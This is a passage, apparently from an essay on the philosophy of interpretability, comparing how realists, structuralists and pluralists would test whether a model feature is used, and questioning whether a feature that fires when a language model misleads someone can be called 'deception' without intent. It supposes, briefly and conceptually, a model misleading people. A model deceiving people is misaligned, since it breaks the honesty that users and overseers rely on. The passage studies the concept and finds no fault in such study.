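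Realists, structuralists and pluralists would test the use claim with different experiments. A realist would try to separate the feature into simpler parts and see which ones matter. A structuralist would test other directions in the same subspace, as in the "planning" example, and a pluralist would compare broad and narrow groups of features. The results would favour realism if the effect were specific to one direction, and structuralism if neighbouring directions had equal effects.

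Williams and colleagues cite a standard philosophical definition of deception as *intentionally* causing someone to believe something false. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. If a model had no intention to mislead, "deception" would be the wrong label even for a feature that passed every test as a unit of the model and fired whenever the model misled someone.
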